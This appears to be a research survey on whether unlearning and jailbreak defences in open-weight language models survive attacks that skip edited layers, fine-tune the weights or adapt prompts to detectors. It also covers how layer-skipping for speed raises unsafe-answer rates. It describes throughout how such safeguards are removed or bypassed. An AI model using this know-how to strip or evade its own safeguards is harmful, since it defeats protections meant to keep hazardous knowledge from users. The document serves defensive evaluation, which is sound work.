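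Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state is enough to bring an answer back, but a defender needs to know whether the answer survives without a layer. If several layers each contribute enough to produce the answer, removing one would do little harm even though restoring one would bring the answer back. So even if facts come from MLPs a third of the way up the model, an edit there might still be easy to skip. Meng and colleagues also measured the MLPs by restoring them in runs of ten neighbouring layers, so their result can't single out a layer.

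Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing mostly didn't predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for the particular fact, and they could often rewrite a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little sign of it.

This finding shows that an edit can work outside the layers where the model recalls a fact. It doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where those layers are. LUNAR, for example, pushes the model towards a refusal but leaves the fact where it was. If the edited layer isn't involved in recalling the fact, an attacker who skips it removes the push and keeps the fact. The best layer for an edit can therefore also be an easy one to skip.

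Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the lead researcher on LUNAR, tested in *TULIP* how early in a model's layers the answer is ready. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU's questions about invented authors. The target learned all the questions, while the oracle learned only the retain set, which leaves out 5 per cent of them. They gave both models the same question and the correct answer so far, then copied the target's residual stream at the last token into the oracle at the same layer. The oracle's remaining layers finished the computation.

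The oracle alone predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the forgotten answers, presumably because many words in TOFU's long answers are easy to guess from the ones before. With the stream copied after the last layer, it predicted all of them. That perfect score is unsurprising, because copying at that point leaves the oracle only the output step, so it would almost have to choose the target's word. How early the copying starts to work is a more useful result.

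Kim and colleagues call this point the formation–readout boundary. For a context $x$ whose correct next token is $t$, it is

$$\ell^\star(x) = \min\{\ell : \text{the oracle outputs } t \text{ when given } h_k(x), \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the target's stream after layer $k$. If the boundary is at layer 14, the stream after layer 14 already determines the word, and layers 15 to 32 only have to turn it into output. Even a model that never learned the fact can do that part. Among the tokens that the oracle couldn't predict alone, the boundary varied widely.

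Whether an edit resists skipping depends mainly on whether it comes before or after the boundary. If the answer is complete after layer 14, skipping an edited layer 19 removes the defence without removing any layer that formed the answer. If the answer isn't complete until layer 24, layer 19 may still contribute to it, and an attacker who skips that layer may lose the contribution. An earlier edit comes before the boundary for more tokens, so the experiment somewhat supports the idea that early edits are harder to skip.

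The support is limited, because Kim and colleagues copied whole streams instead of removing layers. A layer before the boundary may add nothing to a particular answer, or other layers may make up for its absence. Skipping a layer after the boundary could still garble an answer that the stream already contains.

LUNAR's edit, at layer 19, may have been before the boundary. A defender has no oracle to locate the boundary, so Kim and colleagues estimate it with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the model's top choice. Shen and colleagues used the lens on the output of layer 18, just before LUNAR's edit, and found only unrelated words. By this estimate, the answers formed later, and layer 19 may still have been helping to produce them.

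That would fit the large loss of recall when the attack skipped LUNAR's layers. But the lens can miss an answer that the oracle could already read, so the true boundary may be earlier. If the estimate is right, skipping layer 19 did a lot of damage, even though it is past the middle, because these answers formed late. A defender would do better to find out when an answer forms than to rely on a fixed relative depth.

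Kim and colleagues build their own unlearning method on this idea. For each token, they train the model so that the stream at the estimated boundary no longer points towards the correct word. This forgetting signal reaches only the layers up to that token's boundary, but boundaries differ between tokens, so the changes can cover much of the model. To remove every change, an attacker would have to skip a large block of early layers, which would almost certainly ruin the model, though skipping fewer might still recover some answers. The attacks that Kim and colleagues report are reworded questions and rounded weights.

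### What depth tests of other defences show

The best evidence that a defence can work in an early-to-middle layer comes from SafeInt, which defends chat models against jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and add a small trained correction to the stream at the last token after one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + U^\top(Wh + b - Uh)$$

The rows of $U$ define a few directions in the stream. The correction replaces the stream's values along those directions, $Uh$, with trained ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. Training makes what the later layers receive from a jailbreak prompt more like what they receive from an openly harmful request, so that the model refuses the jailbreak prompt.

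In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues applied the correction at layer 12 of 32. They tested it on Vicuna 7B, an older chat model with weak safeguards, using 50 harmful requests. One type of jailbreak succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests without the defence and on none with it. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, fell only from 5.21 to 5.09.

They then tried the correction at different depths in Vicuna, from layer 10 to layer 20. It worked best at layer 13, about two-fifths of the way through the model, and generally worked better in the middle layers than in the later ones. They judged success by whether the reply contained stock refusal phrases, which is a rough measure. The results also don't cover layers 3 to 9.

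SafeInt's position gives it no protection against a white-box attacker. The correction is separate from the layer's own weights, so someone who controls the software could leave it out and still run every layer of the original model. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence, and those attackers succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time, but they could only adapt their prompts, not remove the correction.

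Two other defences are also sensitive to depth. AnchorRep works at half the model's depth but ruins the model when applied slightly earlier. TERM makes the model refuse many harmless requests when applied at the last layer. AnchorRep's result is a particular problem for anyone who wants to move an edit towards the early layers, where skipping a layer does more damage, because the edit itself could ruin the model.

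RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the stream for forget-set prompts towards a random vector, edits early layers by default. Shen and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B with 25 combinations of its two main settings. Whenever the retain-set score stayed above 0.9, the forget-set score was at least 0.75. The lowest forget-set score, 0.08, came with a retain-set score of 0.51. Shen and colleagues suspect that scrambling the stream so early disrupts the abstract representations that would help separate one contract from another.

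The comparison with LUNAR can't isolate the effect of depth, because RMU and LUNAR also push the stream towards different targets. RMU works better in early layers partly because of its settings. Kim and colleagues note that a later version, Adaptive RMU, adjusts the strength of the push to the length of each prompt's stream and works in later layers too.

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-Specific Editing* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues removed layers from chat models to see which ones were necessary for refusing harmful requests. They found several such layers in the early part of the models, then edited these and some others to strengthen the refusals. Their removal test is closer to skipping than the depth tests are, and its result is discouraging for defenders. A model that gives a harmful reply after losing a layer can still write, so at least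 some early layers can be important for safety without being essential for writing an answer.

A depth test compares how well the defence performs across edits to different layers, with the edited layer left in place. It can therefore rule out layers where the edit fails, but it can't show that a successful edit would still work if an attacker skipped that layer.

### An experiment that would decide it

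Skipping an edited layer also removes the edit. Researchers can therefore settle what an attacker would get from any defence confined to layer 10 by skipping that layer in the original model and testing its recall, without building the defence.

Researchers could fine-tune Llama 2 7B on PISTOL's 20 contracts, then skip each of the 32 layers in turn and ask all 400 questions each time. This would produce 12,800 short answers, which is a small job by the standards of this research. No contract has been singled out before unlearning, so the same runs could be scored with each of the 20 as the forget set. This would help with noise, because a single contract has only 20 questions and one lucky guess moves its score by 0.05.

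The researchers should score the forget set and the retain set separately. This would distinguish a layer that holds something specific to one contract from a layer the model needs for contracts in general. The date is protected in either case if the forget-set score is low.

They could then compare these scores with LUNAR's scores for refusal quality at each layer. If recall fell sharply after skipping almost any layer from about 3 to 16, and much less after skipping later ones, editing early would be good general advice. If recall fell only after skipping one of a few scattered layers, a defender should edit those, provided the edit works there. If the model still recalled the contracts whichever single layer was skipped after the first two or three, no one-layer edit beyond that point could resist skipping.

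Attackers would choose the kind of skip that does the least damage, so the experiment should also test skipping only the MLP, which is enough to remove an edit to the down-projection. To account for guessing, the researchers could run the same tests on a model that never saw the forgotten contract. If the two models score about the same with a layer skipped, the attacker has recovered nothing that couldn't be guessed without seeing the contract.

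The experiment should also include facts from pretraining, since Shen and colleagues report the layer-skip attack only on PISTOL. A model has usually seen a famous fact many times in different wordings and may recall it by several routes. If so, a layer that is essential for recalling an invented contract could be easy to skip for the kind of knowledge a developer is more likely to want removed.

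## How do other defences confined to a few layers hold up, and does spreading them help?

Spreading a defence over more layers makes it harder to skip, but does little to stop an attacker who trains the model further. RMU, an unlearning method, changes weights in three neighbouring layers, so an attacker can remove it by skipping those three. Representation rerouting, a defence against harmful answers, changes weights in about two thirds of a model, which is too much to skip. Yet when researchers used each method to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the models on the subject again, both models regained the knowledge within about 30 training steps.

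### How RMU scrambles the stream

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models, along with a benchmark for measuring that knowledge. The benchmark consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model without this knowledge scores about 25 per cent by guessing.

RMU trains the model towards two goals at one chosen layer $l$. Write $h_l(x)$ for the stream after that layer and $h_l^{\text{orig}}(x)$ for the same stream in the original model. The two parts of the loss are averages of

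$$\|h_l(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;\text{ on the forget set,} \qquad \|h_l(x) - h_l^{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2 \;\text{ on the retain set.}$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ is a scaling factor, according to the summary of the method in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). The vector $u$ stays the same throughout training.

LUNAR shifts every forget prompt by the same amount, which preserves the differences between prompts, whereas RMU pushes them all towards a single point that has no meaning for the later layers. If training hit that target exactly, the stream after layer $l$ would be the same for every token of every forget prompt, and the later layers would receive no information about the prompt's content. In practice the model produces gibberish instead of a refusal. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*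 (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this kind of push makes the model less confident about each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

The same researchers found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers, probably because the vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. A target length that far exceeds theirs at layer 7 may be ordinary at layer 25. The researchers developed Adaptive RMU to correct this.

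RMU measures its loss at one layer but updates three. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which describes a forerunner of RMU called CUT, reports that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was sufficient. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model, RMU measures its loss after layer 7 (counting from 0), so by that rule the edit covers layers 5 to 7. It changes only the down-projections in those layers, the same matrices that LUNAR edits.

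### What would skipping do to RMU?

Skipping all three layers would remove RMU completely. As with LUNAR, this would leave the original model without those layers, so the result depends on how much the original needs them.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, gives the best indication of what an attacker might gain. It compares the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original. On hazardous prompts, the two models' residual streams began to differ sharply after layer 7, where the norm of the RMU model's stream also became much larger. When the researchers stopped the model from adding the random vectors, it wrote coherently again and regained about 71 per cent of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45 per cent on cybersecurity.

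The rest of the loss must have another cause. The note suggests that training turned neurons that used to help with hazardous topics into sources of noise, so their original contribution is gone. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive. If it is right, an attacker who skipped those three layers would remove the noise but not restore the contribution, because a skipped layer contributes nothing.

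It is uncertain how much that matters. Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and Chen, Tan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost more accuracy when they removed a layer from its first half than from its second. But missing layers usually reduce performance less on multiple-choice tests, such as WMDP, than on written answers. An RMU model with skipped layers might therefore score well on the benchmark and still be a poor source of detailed information.

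*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) are large comparisons of attacks, but neither includes layer skipping, so they don't help here. The missing measurement would be easy to make on the original Zephyr, without running RMU.

Editing three layers also doesn't guarantee three times the protection of editing one. The multi-layer version of LUNAR trains each edited layer to redirect the residual stream, so any edited layer the attacker misses can still redirect it. RMU trains its three layers together to produce one result at the output of the third. If one of those layers contributes most of the change, an attacker may need to skip fewer than three.

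### Representation rerouting changes most of the model

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed representation rerouting, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, for a different problem. A chat model normally refuses harmful requests, but it can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Rerouting is meant to disrupt the model while it is writing such an answer, whatever prompt led to it.

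The training data consists of harmful text and ordinary conversations. For the harmful text, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h^{\text{orig}}, h^{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $h^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's stream and $h^{\text{new}}$ is the stream in the model being trained. If the two have a cosine of 0.8, the loss is 0.8. It falls to zero once they are at right angles, and turning the stream any further gains nothing. A second loss keeps the stream for ordinary text close to its original value. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

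RMU needs a random target, which Zou and colleagues found takes a lot of tuning. Rerouting avoids this tuning because any direction at right angles to the original representation will do. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rerouting cut the average success rate over nine attacks and a test with no attack from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00.

Zou and colleagues measure the loss at layers 10 and 20, which makes rerouting look like a defence at two layers. But they train LoRA matrices in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the same layers when it re-implemented the method, though with more training than Zou and colleagues had reported needing. What an attacker has to skip depends on where the weights changed, and in a 32-layer model the difference is large:

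| Defence | Where training measures the stream | Layers with changed weights | Share of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR, one layer | The edited layer | 1 | 3% |
| LUNAR, three layers | Each edited layer | 3 | 9% |
| RMU | The last edited layer | 3 | 9% |
| Rerouting | Layers 10 and 20 | 21 | 66% |

The 21 layers include the first, and removing the first layer alone ruins nearly every model. An attacker therefore can't remove all of rerouting by skipping layers and still have a working model.

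The attacker could skip a few of the edited layers and hope that the rest no longer reroute properly. We can't tell from the residual equation whether this would work, because the remaining model is neither the original nor fully defended. If each edited layer turns the residual stream a little, skipping a few should weaken the defence gradually. If the later edited layers rely on a change that an early one makes, skipping that early layer could disable much of the defence. To find out, experimenters would have to skip different groups of layers and score both harmful answers and general ability.

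### Changed weights and run-time additions

Some defences, such as SafeInt's correction or a fixed vector added to the stream at a chosen layer, are applied by the software that runs the model and are not part of its weights. A white-box attacker who leaves out such an addition gets the complete original model back, whereas one who skips the layers containing a weight edit also loses those layers. Adding the vector at every layer doesn't help, because the attacker can leave out 32 vectors as easily as one.

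LoRA can fall on either side of this line. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it was and adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$. If the developer publishes $W$ and $BA$ as separate files, the defence is optional. Shen and colleagues therefore merge the two when they combine LoRA with LUNAR, so that the published matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

If one entry of $W$ is 0.30 and the matching entry of $BA$ is 0.05, the attacker sees only their sum, 0.35, and can't tell how much of it is the defence. Hiding the edit this way doesn't help if the undefended model is already public. For example, an attacker who wants Llama 3 without rerouting can download the original. A weight edit can protect an open-weight model only if its developer applies the edit before the first release and never publishes the original.

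### What does it cost to edit more layers?

Each extra layer that a defender edits can also disturb answers that the model should keep. Shen and colleagues measured this by comparing LUNAR's one-layer and multi-layer versions. The table gives deviation scores, where lower is better.

| Model | PISTOL, one layer | PISTOL, several | TOFU, one layer | TOFU, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
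| Gemma 7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.9 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 14.8 |

Only Qwen2-7B on PISTOL got clearly worse. Nearly all of its score of 10.1 comes from the retain set. Forgetting one contract leaves 380 questions to keep, so the drop of 0.043 in retain-set ROUGE-1 is roughly equal to 16 more wrong answers. That is a real loss, but DPO, the best other unlearning method on this test that doesn't retrain the model from scratch, did worse, with a score of 24.6.

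It is unclear why Qwen2-7B is the exception. The first layer LUNAR selects is the one that gives the best refusals, so any additional layer is a second choice, which may be worse in some models than in others. Qwen2-7B's refusal quality also fell slightly, from 0.640 to 0.609, while Gemma 7B's rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Qwen2-7B lost very little on TOFU, so the loss depends on the data as well as the model.

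It's also hard to tell how much protection Qwen2-7B gained along with its extra errors, since Shen and colleagues don't report a skip test of the one-layer version. The decision to edit more layers is easier for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, because the additional layers cause almost no extra errors.

TULIP, which chooses a separate layer for each token to be forgotten, spreads its edit much further. Kim and colleagues also use a retain loss that keeps the stream for other questions close to the original after every layer. Because this includes the last layer, training can change weights anywhere in the model, even beyond the layers that the forgetting signal reaches. An attacker might therefore have to remove every layer to skip all the changed ones.

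This spread doesn't seem to make TULIP a worse unlearning method. Kim and colleagues compared it with LUNAR and RMU on forget quality and utility. Forget quality is the result of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be told apart from one that never saw the forgotten data. A value near 0 means the two are easy to tell apart. Utility is how well the model still answers other questions.

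| | TULIP | LUNAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B on PISTOL: forget quality | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B on PISTOL: utility | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of TOFU: forget quality | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of TOFU: utility | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

TULIP had lower utility than LUNAR in the first case and higher utility in the second. The forget-quality scores are somewhat unfair to LUNAR because it is designed to make the model decline to answer, whereas a model that had never seen the data would usually guess. But with Llama 3.2 3B and the same TOFU split, LUNAR had the higher forget quality, 0.37 against TULIP's 0.16.

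TULIP and LUNAR also differ in what they train the stream to do, so the table can't isolate the effect of editing more layers. Kim and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found that choosing the layer separately for each input improved existing methods too, so spreading an edit can be good for unlearning itself. Resistance to skipping would be a side benefit, as long as a partial skip didn't recover the answers.

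### Watching several layers at once

Spreading can also help a defence that only reads the stream. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined JBShield, a detector that looks for two warning signs in the stream, each at a single layer. The JBShield paper had reported that one type of adversarial prompt never got past the detector on Llama-3-8B. When Derya and Sunar adapted the prompts to the detector, the prompts succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average.

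They then built a replacement, representation trajectory verification (RTV). It starts from a direction in the stream that is associated with refusing. For each prompt, RTV measures how closely the stream follows that direction at several layers and several tokens, which gives 15 numbers, $z$. It then calculates how unusual they are:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for known prompts and $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers normally vary, alone and together. Suppose that the measurement typically varies by 0.02 at one layer and by 0.10 at another. A departure of 0.10 is then five times the usual variation at the first layer but nothing special at the second. A prompt can look normal at each layer and still stand out because the combination is odd.

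RTV distinguished the adapted prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack prompt higher than a random normal one.) Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV itself, assuming the attacker knows exactly how it works. The best attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

They think RTV works because an attacker has to suppress the model's refusal and keep the stream looking normal at every measured point, and these aims conflict. Using more numbers isn't enough to explain it in their view, since attackers have beaten detectors that read thousands. Their explanation is plausible, but RTV differs from JBShield in what it measures as well as where, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of adding layers.

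All these tests used adversarial prompts, and none skipped a layer. RTV isn't part of the model's weights, so anyone who can skip layers can also switch it off. Reading several layers helps against people who can only send prompts to a hosted model, but it protects a downloaded model no better than a single-layer detector does.

### What does passing a skip test show?

If a defended model passes a skip test, an attacker can't get useful answers by removing the layers tested, but the model may still contain the knowledge it was meant to forget. Relearning tests check for this by training the model briefly on the forgotten subject and measuring how fast its scores recover.

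*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. One version used TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. Each run ended once accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 0.60, or after about 500 steps. The table shows results for a learning rate (the size of each training step) of $10^{-5}$, averaged over three runs.

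| Model | Accuracy before | Steps | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.482 | 20 | 0.629 |
| Rerouting | 0.251 | 23 | 0.610 |
| RMU | 0.259 | 30 | 0.634 |
| TAR | 0.290 | 66 | 0.638 |

Training stopped as soon as a model passed the threshold, so the final accuracies aren't upper limits, and the step counts are more informative. The rerouting model needed only about three steps more than a model that had forgotten nothing, and RMU needed ten more. The individual counts look like multiples of ten, so even these gaps may be partly due to how often the researchers checked.

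Editing more layers didn't help here. Rerouting changed about seven times as many layers as RMU, if Rosati and colleagues used the usual settings, but its model relearned slightly faster. That makes sense, because further training can adjust every weight in the model and so can undo an edit without removing a layer. A defence can therefore be very easy to train away even if it is practically impossible to bypass by skipping layers.

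A high score after relearning doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along, because training on biology also teaches biology. Even the model without unlearning improved from 0.482 to 0.629. A better comparison is with a model whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its training data. At the same learning rate, it had reached only 0.476 after 510 steps, although it started from 0.408, well above the unlearned models. The comparison is rough because this model was trained separately, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that RMU and rerouting mostly hide knowledge that the model still has.

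The results also depend heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate in the table, TAR's accuracy was still only 0.307 after 510 steps. Someone who tested only that setting would have concluded that TAR was very robust.

Rosati and colleagues tried to do better with SpecDef, which rescales weights in five randomly chosen layers and adjusts nearby weights to compensate. The model behaves as before but becomes numerically unstable during training. At strong enough settings, training broke the model at every learning rate they tried. Benchmark scores before training changed by about a point at most.

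The SpecDef paper also proves a limit on this approach. Under standard assumptions about the network, only the weight matrices offer unlimited control over how fast a model can learn, and an attacker who knows enough can undo that control with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. SpecDef may therefore prevent accidental misuse or stop unskilled attackers, but it can't guarantee security against a capable one. It probably wouldn't stop a layer-skip attack on the underlying unlearning method either, because skipping involves no training.

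### Why one kind of test isn't enough

Che and colleagues show how much a defence's ranking can depend on the attack. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried eleven attacks on the results. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six altered the weights or the residual stream. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. These scores aren't comparable with Rosati and colleagues' because they were measured differently.

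| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Prompt attacks recovered almost none of what the rerouting model had lost, but tampering recovered most of it. RMU did worse than rerouting against prompt attacks and better against tampering. TAR had trouble writing fluently, though it otherwise looks best overall. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

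Fine-tuning undid the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, and similar attacks tended to succeed on the same models, so evaluators may need only a few attacks if they choose very different ones. It is unknown whether layer skipping belongs with one of the existing groups of attacks or would reveal a separate weakness, so a good result on these eleven can't replace a skip test.

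Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine tampering attacks, trying many settings for each. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and whether its answer was specific and convincing. At least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 for every model, including versions defended with rerouting and TAR. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models resist better.

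Developers' own tests can overstate how well a defence works. In Zou and colleagues' evaluation, an attack on the model's input vectors succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time against rerouting on Llama 3 and 15.7 per cent on Mistral. Derya and Sunar report that two other researchers later modified that attack and reached a 100 per cent success rate on both models. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same pattern in tests of relearning, where papers proposing a defence often claim that it withstands thousands of training steps, but independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

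Skip tests would benefit from a rule used by Hossain and colleagues, who count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that rule, the attack settings that maximised harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, leaving a model that complies with requests but may be too damaged to give dangerous help. A layer-skip attack can damage a model in the same way. With the same limit, testers could report the most an attacker recovers while the model still works, and compare one-layer, three-layer and widely spread defences on equal terms.

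## What happens to safety when layers are skipped for speed?

Skipping layers for speed can make a model much more likely to help with harmful requests, even when its scores on ordinary tests barely change. FlexiDepth, a system that decides for each token which layers to run, scored only 1.4 points below the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU. But it gave unsafe answers to 55 per cent of the prompts in one jailbreak set, compared with 9 per cent for the full model. People sending such prompts don't need to control which layers run, because the company serving the model may already skip some. A method that uses the skipped layers to check the output afterwards avoids this loss of safety.

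### How engineers skip layers

A model copes better with missing layers if it has had to work without them during training. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, introduced LayerDrop, which skips randomly chosen layers at each training step. An engineer can later delete layers, such as every other one, without retraining the model. Fan and colleagues found that models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same pruning. To prepare a model of $N$ layers to run with only $r$, the ideal share of layers to skip in training is $1 - r/N$, or a quarter for a 16-layer model that will run with 12.

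LayerDrop should also help an attacker who skips an edited layer, since the rest of the model has been trained to work without it. This is an inference, as the LayerDrop experiments did not involve defences.

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, used similar training for early exit. They drop later layers more often than earlier ones and train the output step to read the stream after any layer. Stopping early still lowers performance considerably. On NaturalQuestions, a test of open-ended factual questions, Llama 2 7B scored 25.1 per cent with all 32 layers and practically zero when stopped after layer 16. With LayerSkip training, it scored 4 per cent at that depth.

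They therefore use early exit only to write a draft. The early layers generate several tokens, and the remaining layers check them all at once, which is faster than running the whole model for each token. If the draft answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure" but the full model would have begun with "I", the check replaces "Sure" with "I" and discards the rest of the draft, and drafting continues from there. If the model always picks its most probable token, the final output is the same as the full model's. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times.

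LayerSkip training changes the model, and the check only guarantees the same output as the full retrained model. The training lowered Llama 3 8B's full-depth MMLU score from 66.5 to 60.5 and its GSM8K score from 54.2 to 45.0. A developer who had tested the original model's safety would have to test the retrained model too.

Routers choose layers separately for each token. In the design by Zeng, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling*, a small router reads the token's stream before each layer and decides whether the layer should run:

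$$x_{l+1} = x_l + m_l\, g_l(x_l), \qquad m_l = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

A training penalty keeps the share of tokens that use each layer close to a chosen budget. With 48 layers and a budget of 25 per cent, a token goes through about 12 layers. When a token skips a layer, the layer still computes the token's keys and values, the vectors later tokens use to attend to it. Zeng and colleagues found that predictions got worse without these vectors.

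| Method | Layers that run | Same text as the full model? |
|---|---|---|
| LayerDrop, then pruning | A fixed subset | No |
| Early exit alone | The first layers | No |
| Early exit with checking | All, but the later ones only for checking | Yes, if it always picks the most probable token |
| Per-token routing | A different subset for each token | No |

### Safety in a routed model

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, compared the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FlexiDepth, which can skip only layers 17 to 32 of the same model. WildGuard, a model trained to judge safety, labelled the complete answers. The last column of the table shows SafeDepth, the router they designed as a remedy.

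| | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.8% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| MMLU | 67.0% | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

FlexiDepth's rate of unsafe answers rose by 8 percentage points on HarmBench's ordinary requests and by 46 points when the requests came with jailbreaks. A safety test without jailbreaks would have missed most of this increase. FlexiDepth also refused more harmless requests, so it had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more compliant.

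Most of the damage seems to happen while the model reads the prompt. When Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers during reading, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 9.6 per cent. When they restored them only while the model wrote its answer, the rate was 36.4 per cent. They compare both figures with FlexiDepth's usual rate of 41.67 per cent, but that comparison is less reliable because the samples probably differ. A rate of 41.67 per cent is possible with 96 prompts but not with 250, while the other two rates are possible with 250 but not with 96.

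The model also refused more of XSTest's harmless requests when the layers were restored only during reading (27.6 per cent) than when they were restored in both phases (7.2 per cent).

### Restoring one layer at a time

Li and Harris then restored single layers, from 17 to 32, and left the rest of the routing as it was. These are the results they give for WildJailbreak prompts:

| Layer restored | When | Harmful answers |
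|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| 18 | Reading the prompt | 21.9% |
| 20 | Reading the prompt | 21.9% |
| 23 | Reading the prompt | 46.9% |
| 32 | Reading the prompt | 50.0% |
| 18 | Writing the answer | 50.0% |
| 18 | Both | 21.9% |

Restoring some other layers made the model less safe. Li and Harris conclude that safety depends on which layers run, not just how many. But restoring a layer affects only the tokens that would have skipped it. If the router seldom skips a layer, restoring it would have little effect even if refusal depended on it. The result for layer 32 therefore doesn't rule out that refusal depends on that layer.

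They don't state how many prompts they used for this test, but the rates fit 32 or a multiple of 32. If there were 32, restoring layer 18 or 20 reduced the harmful answers from 16 to 7, and restoring layer 23 prevented just one. A drop of nine is unlikely to be chance. But layers 18 and 20 had the strongest effects reported among 16 layers, and those effects may well be smaller on new prompts. The starting rate of 50.0 per cent also differs from the 41.67 per cent in the main comparison, so the prompts or settings were probably different.

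The routed model often answers harmful requests even when its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. A simple classifier reading the residual stream after layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were still detected as harmful at layer 20 but led to a harmful answer.

Skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged, yet restoring layer 18 or 20 had a large effect. Both results can be true if the model usually still refuses when any single late layer is missing and fails to refuse only when several are. Putting one back could then be enough to restore the refusal.

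Layers 18 and 20 are just past the middle of the model, whereas Zhao, Li and colleagues found that removing certain early layers made chat models answer harmful requests. The two findings are compatible because FlexiDepth always runs layers 1 to 16, so the test couldn't have shown that any of those layers mattered.

### The proposed remedy and its cost

SafeDepth leaves Llama's weights unchanged and adds a router and a small adapter that approximates each skipped layer. Li and Harris first train both to save computation while keeping the output close to the full model's. Then they look for prompts that still get unsafe answers, change the routing at one layer, and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they narrow the change down to particular tokens and train the router to prefer it. Some of these changes skip a layer that the router would have run.

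SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth on every set of harmful requests tested, but it still gave unsafe answers to WildJailbreak prompts 3.6 times as often as the full model. It also lost 8 points on MMLU.

How much computation SafeDepth saves depends on the prompts. On GSM8K, it used 30 per cent less than the full model. On harmful WildJailbreak prompts, it used 35 per cent more, because its answers averaged 252 tokens, compared with 123 for the full model. The full model was also safer on these prompts, but it was more cautious than necessary, refusing 22 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 9 per cent for SafeDepth.

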